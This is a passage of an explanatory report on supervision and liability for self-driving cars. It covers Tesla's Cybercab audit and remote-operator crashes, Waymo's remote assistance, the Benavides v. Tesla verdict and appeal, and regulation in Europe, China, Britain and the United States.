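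Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep the whole response confidential. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) found no information in the public version. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, sees no reasonable reading of the standards under which the Cybercab could comply. IBTimes Australia's *NHTSA Opens Safety Audit Of Tesla's Cybercab Robotaxi* reported that Koopman expected Tesla to try a "creative interpretation" that regulators might take years to resolve while the cars stayed on the road. NHTSA has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

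A car with no driver has no use for a brake pedal, so the audit is not evidence that the Cybercab brakes badly. Leaving out the controls does make a stuck car harder to move. A police officer can get into a Model Y and drive it out of the way. To move a Cybercab, emergency workers have to show identification to a camera on the door pillar and then use the car's touchscreen, according to UA.News' *Tesla seeks confidentiality for NHTSA Cybercab safety response*.

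### Speed near schools

In September 2026 someone petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla taxis for exceeding the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence was three videos from social media and one complaint to the agency, with no crashes or injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to grant the petition. Its deadline is about 21 January 2027, and a formal defect investigation might begin only after that decision.

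Four reports are too few to show how often the taxis speed. Infobae, citing Electrek, notes that responsibility for speeding differs between privately owned cars and driverless taxis. An owner who sets FSD to its fastest profile chooses to speed and can brake near a school, whereas Tesla alone determines the speed of a driverless taxi, and a Cybercab has no brake pedal for its passenger.

### How a Waymo taxi gets help

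Waymo's remote staff do not normally drive the cars. For example, a taxi might come to a street where cones block the right-hand lane and a lorry partly blocks the left. The software detects the cones and the lorry but cannot determine whether the street is closed. It sends a request to a remote assistant, with live camera images and a picture of what it has detected.

The request contains a specific question, such as whether the road ahead is closed. The assistant looks at the images and answers, marks a lane as blocked, or suggests a path round the lorry. Waymo's software then checks the suggestion against its own sensors. If a pedestrian steps out from behind the lorry, the car stops for them whatever the assistant suggested.

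Waymo described this division of work in a letter to Senator Markey in February 2026, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control*. It said that the software can accept or reject advice and that its staff had never driven a car remotely, with one exception. To clear a lane, trained staff could move a stranded car forward at up to 2 mph with the steering held at fixed angles. Waymo said it had used this only in training.

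Waymo also told Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time, when it had about 3,000 cars. That is about one assistant for every 43 cars. If a third of the cars were parked or charging, there would have been about 29 cars on the road for each assistant.

With these numbers, assistants cannot watch every car constantly. An assistant who looked at 43 cars in turn would have about 1.4 seconds a minute for each. Uber's test car detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit her, so an assistant switching between cars this way would probably have been looking at another car for all of that time.

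Remote staff can also give wrong advice. According to the NTSB's preliminary report on one of the Austin school-bus cases, a Waymo stopped and sent a remote assistant a question about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, so the taxi drove past the bus.

### When many cars ask at once

Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, but many of them got stuck. The company had designed the software to send a remote assistant a confirmation request in some cases. When lights went out across much of the city, many requests arrived at once and backed up, and cars waited in the street for replies.

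A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen. If 70 assistants each take 30 seconds to answer a request, together they can answer 140 a minute. On an ordinary day, 3,000 cars each asking once an hour would send 50 requests a minute, well within that capacity. But if 800 cars in one city ask at about the same moment, the last will wait nearly six minutes. By then, some will have reached another dead traffic light or will be stuck behind a Waymo that is still waiting. Waymo has not published its request rate or answering time, so both are assumptions here.

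A taxi company saves money by sharing a few remote assistants among many cars, which works as long as the cars need help at different times. A power cut, flood or earthquake can make many of them need help at once. Private cars with FSD do not have this problem, because each has a supervisor in the driver's seat who can take the wheel without waiting for an assistant.

Waymo could hire more remote assistants, but most would be idle on normal days. Instead, it chose to give the software information about power cuts so that cars would make fewer requests for help at junctions where the traffic lights are out. This shortens the queue of requests by leaving more decisions to the software, so it is an improvement only if those decisions are safe.

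### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's remote staff can take over the driving. NHTSA's file includes five crashes in which a remote operator had taken control of a taxi. In July 2025 a monitor in Austin could not get a stopped car to move. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left and drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026 another remote operator drove a taxi into a barrier at an Austin construction site at 9 mph.

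The next three collisions were with a tree stump in Houston in May and, in August, a parked SUV in Dallas and a large rubbish bin in Austin. In both August collisions, the car was moving at about 1 mph or less and had no passengers. The Dallas taxi had stopped between a concrete mixer and the SUV, and the operator then tried to squeeze it through.

Driving through a screen is difficult because the operator sees only what the cameras show, cannot feel the car touch a kerb, and works with a delay while images reach the operator and commands return to the car. At 9 mph a car covers about a metre in a quarter of a second, which matters in a gap with a few centimetres to spare. At 65 mph it would cover seven metres, so the method suits only low speeds.

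These five crashes do not show that remote driving is worse than leaving the software in charge. Operators take over when a car is already stuck, so they get the most awkward manoeuvres. Tesla also does not say how often they take over, so the number of crashes per takeover is not publicly known.

Motorhead argues that the takeovers cast doubt on Tesla's claim to have a Level 4 system. Under the SAE definitions, a Level 4 system must reach a safe stop by itself, after which a person can move the car without changing the system's level. Tesla's claim would fail if it relied on remote staff to prevent crashes while the car was moving. The five crashes mostly began with stuck or very slow cars, which is consistent with staff taking over after the system had reached a safe stop, but Tesla has not published enough to confirm this.

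### Whether the supervisor has only moved

Some people see remote staff as safety drivers who have moved to a desk, and this view has some merit. Companies pay remote staff because stranded taxis would otherwise block streets until someone arrived to move them. Tesla's transition also supports this view, since employees followed behind the first cars it ran without a monitor inside.

But an assistant who waits for a request cannot catch errors that the system misses, which a Level 2 driver is required to do. Waymo's remote staff, for example, did not stop its cars from entering floods and closed motorway lanes. If a car wrongly classed a closed lane as open, there was no reason for it to request help. The low injury rate must therefore come mainly from the software, with assistants helping when it detects uncertainty.

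The two kinds of help also fail differently. If a driver supervising FSD looks away, a lorry that the system has not detected can kill them within seconds. When a Waymo assistant is slow to answer, the taxi usually remains stationary. This can still do serious harm if the taxi is blocking an ambulance or standing in a fast lane, but the car does not depend on a person's reaction time to avoid a collision.

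Waymo has ended constant human supervision on the streets where its taxis run without a driver, and has replaced it with a much smaller human role. Tesla may have done the same, and its lack of reported injuries is consistent with that. To show it, Tesla would have to publish how many cars each remote operator handles, how often operators take control, and whether they ever do so before the car asks for help.

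## 2019 to 2026: who answers for a crash, and what regulators allow

When a supervised car crashes, the driver is held responsible first, and the maker pays only if a court finds that the car was defective or that the maker misled people or failed to warn them. This gives carmakers a financial reason to keep a person in the driver's seat. In most countries, carmakers can also get permission to sell a car more easily if a driver must supervise it.

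### What it would cost to let owners stop watching

Suppose a maker has sold one million cars, each car drives itself 12,000 miles a year, and there is one serious injury claim per 10 million miles. Each claim costs $1 million. These figures are hypothetical.

1 million cars × 12,000 miles = 12 billion miles a year

12 billion ÷ 10 million = 1,200 claims a year

1,200 × $1 million = $1.2 billion a year

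While the cars are at Level 2, drivers and their insurers pay most of the cost of serious injury claims. If the maker tells owners they can stop watching, it takes on that cost, which is $1,200 per car each year, or $100 a month. On these numbers, serious injury claims alone would use up all of Tesla's $99 monthly FSD subscription, before any minor collisions or legal fees.

The assumed claim rate is not especially high. On the city streets where Waymo operates, average human drivers would have about two fatal or serious-injury crashes per 10 million miles. The imaginary car has half as many claims, although it would also drive on motorways much of the time, where people crash less.

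If better software cut claims to one per 100 million miles, the cost would fall to $10 per car each month, which a subscription could easily cover. Owners should also pay less for insurance once they are no longer responsible for crashes, so the maker could charge them more. The cost is therefore a reason to wait only until the software is very good.

Two risks are harder to price. A software fault can affect every car at once, and a jury can award far more than a million dollars. In 2025 a Florida jury made an award against Tesla so large that five like it would cost as much as all 1,200 claims in the example.

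### The Uber operator's conviction

After Uber's crash in Tempe, prosecutors charged the operator in the driver's seat with negligent homicide, which carries a prison sentence of at least one year, according to Scripps News. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported. She had told police that Elaine Herzberg "came out of nowhere". Uber faced no criminal charge because an Arizona prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for one.

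In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it tends to take the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person absorbs blame and so protects the system and the company behind it. Her examples included the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had a partial meltdown in 1979, and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

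An obvious objection to Elish's argument is that drivers agree to watch the road and can brake. Uber paid its operator to watch, and Tesla's owners must accept that duty on a screen before they can use Autosteer. Uber's operator would probably have had time to act if she had been watching, so she had more control than the argument assumes.

But a person who agrees to watch may still be unable to do so for hours while nothing happens. The company decides how long the shifts are, how many people are in the car and what the car does when they look away. Uber, for instance, had removed several safeguards. So Elish's point about how blame is divided can hold even when the person in the seat was careless. It is strongest when an attentive driver would have had almost no time to act, as when a car on FSD stops at a red light and then suddenly drives through it.

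People outside the car haven't agreed to anything, even if the driver has. In a bystander's case against Tesla, a jury had to divide the blame.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, a man was driving his Model S home with Autopilot on along Card Sound Road in Key Largo, Florida, a mostly unlit country road with two lanes and no central divider. Tesla's manual reserved Autosteer for highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it there, with cruise control limited to 45 mph. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out these facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025).

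He pressed the accelerator and raised the speed to 62 mph. About a minute before the crash, the dashboard displayed a warning that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo was severely injured.

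The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not brake or sound an alert. Autopilot switched off 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away, and showed only a visual message. The driver later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at that speed.

Tesla's records showed that the driver was a poor supervisor. In three months Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, put the car in park, shifted back into drive and switched Autopilot on again. Autopilot had locked him out once on the trip that ended in the crash. He testified that he knew he had to watch for stop signs but believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

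In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on the driver, who had already settled with the victims, and 33% on Tesla. According to Insurance Journal (2026), Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, which implies total losses of about $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish Tesla rather than compensate the victims. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement offer, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025).

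The verdict left the main responsibility with the driver. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers themselves. Under the same division of fault, a driver who sued Tesla would have collected nothing in most states. The case mainly exposes carmakers to claims from people outside the car, who had no part in supervising it.

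### The dispute over what Tesla should have built

The plaintiffs faulted the car for lacking software to keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, a camera to check whether the driver was watching, and automatic brakes that could respond to objects outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately.

Tesla (2025) replied that no car could have prevented the crash, and that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It argued that almost any safety feature, including the seat belt, might encourage a few people to take risks, and that makers will stop offering such features if juries punish them whenever one of those people crashes.

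The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other business groups joined, calls this an "innovation tax". It adds that a car designed to brake for objects outside its lane would sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind might hit it. In Curley (2026), *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, an association of plaintiffs' lawyers argues instead that the prospect of paying damages encourages companies to make safer products.

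The business groups are right about the trade-off in braking, but they are less convincing when they say buyers in 2019 could not have expected limits on where the system worked or a camera to monitor the driver. GM had sold a car with both since 2017, the year the NTSB asked Tesla and other makers for similar safeguards. Tesla's stronger claim is that no car had all three features.

Tesla also has a serious argument about what caused the crash. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that keeping Autopilot off that road would not have stopped the driver from accelerating, and that he might have reached for his phone in any car. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Without Autopilot, the car might have drifted and made him look up sooner, but nobody can prove it. One expert theorized that a longer lockout would have prevented the crash, according to Marquette Law School's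 *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*.

### The appeal

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Florida. In September, the victims' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that the driver was misled about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

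The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that they want the court to limit punitive damages to three times the compensation if it does not reverse the verdict. Tesla has asked for the same limit and for deeper cuts. The table shows, in millions of dollars, what Tesla would pay in each case.

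| Outcome | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The verdict stands | 42.6 | 200 | 242.6 |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | 42.6 | 127.8 | 170.4 |
| The deeper cuts that Tesla requested from the trial judge | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| Complete reversal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The court could also order a new trial. Tesla's best precedent on punitive damages is a 2025 ruling in which a Florida state court refused to allow them over the fatal crash at Delray Beach. Tesla says the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same.

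Legislators could also shift responsibility for crashes. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems stalled in committee in March 2026, according to ifeng's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), but its sponsor could introduce it again. Such a law would make supervised driving systems cheaper for companies to sell and reduce the pressure on them to monitor the drivers who supervise the cars.

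### Settlements after the verdict

Before Benavides, Tesla had often successfully blamed the driver. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Tesla settled the Mountain View case shortly before trial.

Tesla has settled more cases since the Florida verdict. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports at least four by February 2026. Another settlement involved Johna Story, 71, who had got out of her car on an Arizona highway to direct traffic around earlier crashes in blinding sun. A Model Y on FSD hit her. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes her death as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter had sued Tesla and the driver.

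In September 2026 Tesla settled a case over a February 2023 crash in California, in which a Model S hit a parked fire engine at about 70 mph, killing the driver and injuring his brother. At trial, the case might have gone further than Benavides on advertising. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial* that the judge had found the name "Autopilot" "plausibly misleading". He also allowed the family to rely on Musk's public claims, including that Autopilot was "probably better" than a human driver.

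When Tesla settles a case, the amount and the evidence stay private, so other carmakers have little information for estimating what a Level 2 crash might cost them. A settlement also does not establish that Tesla was at fault. No later jury verdict has shown whether Benavides was exceptional.

### The name "Autopilot"

In 2022 California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". In December 2025 the department adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" broke state law. The judge had proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state, but the department gave the company time to change its marketing instead.

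Tesla avoided a halt to sales by dropping the name "Autopilot" from its California marketing in early 2026. It kept "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

Tesla defended the old name by pointing out that an aircraft's autopilot also needs a pilot. But most car buyers have never flown a plane, and many associate the word with a machine that needs no help. The Benavides driver said that Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase, so the effect of advertising on any one person is hard to establish. A more accurate name is easy to adopt and removes one reason for an owner to think that watching is optional, but it does not address the trust that grows over months of trouble-free driving.

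In Europe and China, Tesla sells much the same software under the name "Tesla Assisted Driving". The name indicates that the driver is in charge, as the rules there require.

### Europe: approval before sale

A carmaker needs regulatory approval before it can sell a new model in the European Union. For Level 2 systems, the main rules are in UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024. It calls them "driver control assistance systems" and keeps the driver responsible throughout. The car has to check that the driver is paying attention and give increasingly strong warnings if they are not. Eyes-off driving is covered by a separate rule, Regulation 157, so a carmaker cannot turn a Level 2 system into an eyes-off system just by changing what it tells the owner.

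Some FSD functions went beyond Regulation 171, so Tesla also used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law. This article allows a country to approve new technology that existing rules do not accommodate, if the maker shows that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. Tesla applied through the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, which was due to decide around 10 April 2026, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. The RDW approved the system, and other countries could then choose to recognise its decision.

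By early December twelve European countries allowed it, including Italy, which approved it in November. Member states are due to vote on EU-wide approval on 15 December. At least 15 of the 27 must agree, and they must represent at least 65% of the EU's population (DonanımHaber, 2026). If all twelve are members and vote in favour, Tesla needs three more. France's transport minister has promised his support, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving gets partial approval in China, but it’s still hands-on* (2026), and France's vote would reduce that to two. The population test may be harder to meet, since Germany alone has nearly a fifth of the EU's people.

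The driver would remain responsible whichever way the vote went. A vote in favour would put more supervised cars into use, but Tesla would still need a different approval before it could tell owners they may take their eyes off the road. Europe's rules therefore prolong supervision, but they also make it stricter than in the United States, which has no federal standard for driver monitoring.

### China: tighter rules after a fatal crash

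On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 crashed on a motorway in Anhui province, killing three students. Xiaomi said the car had been driving in its assisted mode at 116 km/h when it detected an obstruction at roadworks. It warned the driver and began to slow down. The driver took over, but within a few seconds the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h.

Unlike in the Williston and Mountain View crashes, the system in the SU7 detected the problem and alerted the driver, but the driver had very little time to respond. In April the industry ministry told carmakers not to exaggerate what their systems could do and tightened its control over software updates. In September 2025 it published a draft of a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, intended to apply from 2027, which would require cars to monitor both the driver's hands and gaze. Better monitoring could have made the SU7's driver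 ready to respond sooner, but it could not have given the driver a longer warning.

In December 2026 Tesla began offering its software to Chinese owners under these stricter conditions, for a single payment of 64,000 yuan (about $9,600). Teslarati calls the approval partial. It covers only cars with Tesla's newer computer, and drivers must keep their hands on the wheel, unlike in the United States. A year earlier, according to Teslarati, Musk had expected full approval by about March 2026.

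China is prolonging supervision for private owners and making it more demanding. The government is also testing eyes-off cars under Level 3 permits, and the operators of the pilot program are responsible for those cars. It has kept the two arrangements separate so that a company cannot sell a Level 2 system and hint that nobody needs to watch it.

### Britain: a legal way to hand over responsibility

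Britain has gone furthest in setting out in law who is responsible for a self-driving car. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. Ministers must set the safety standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers". Once a car is authorised, a company, usually the maker, is responsible for how it drives.

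A person in the driver's seat of an authorised car is called the "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, prosecutors cannot charge that person with offences such as speeding or dangerous driving. The person must still take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time, and they keep duties other than driving, such as insuring the car. If someone is injured, a 2018 law requires the insurer to pay the victim first, then allows it to recover the money from the maker.

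Victims can be paid without proving which line of code failed, and drivers do not go to court for the software's mistakes. This addresses much of Elish's complaint. The Act also lets the government reserve terms such as "self-driving" for authorised cars, so that makers cannot use them to sell a car that the driver must supervise.

The Act could shorten the time that drivers have to supervise their cars, because it gives makers a clear way to take over responsibility. But it does not make doing so any cheaper, and the driver of a car that falls just short of the standard keeps every duty they had before. British owners have to keep watching the road until a private car meets that standard. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with small trials of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026.

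### The United States: easy to sell, harder to leave unsupervised

American carmakers certify their own cars, so Tesla did not need federal approval to sell FSD. NHTSA can act only after a product is on sale, and its inquiries into FSD have taken years. Owners have continued to supervise the software during that time, while Tesla has kept changing it.

States regulate driverless cars, and their rules differ widely. California requires one permit to test with a safety driver, another to test without one and a third to offer the cars to the public. A taxi company also needs permission from a second agency before it can charge for driverless rides. Texas has a simpler system, in which a company gets authorisation by declaring that its cars meet the state's requirements. The difference helps explain why Tesla runs taxis without an employee on board in Austin but not in the Bay Area.

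Federal rules also limit cars without pedals or a steering wheel, because exemptions like the one NHTSA gave Zoox cover at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The SELF DRIVE Act, a 2026 House bill, would raise that limit to 90,000 and require makers to prepare a written safety case. The Stay in Your Lane Act, proposed by Senators Markey and Blumenthal, would make companies define where their automated systems can operate safely and keep them there. Under such a rule, Autopilot would not have run on Card Sound Road in 2019.

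One bill's higher limit on exemptions would end human supervision of taxis sooner, because companies could build far more cars that have no place for a driver. The other's limits on where a system works would keep drivers supervising, but only on roads where they have fewer of the system's mistakes to catch. Neither bill would make carmakers pay for crashes of privately owned cars, so carmakers would still save money by telling owners to watch the road.
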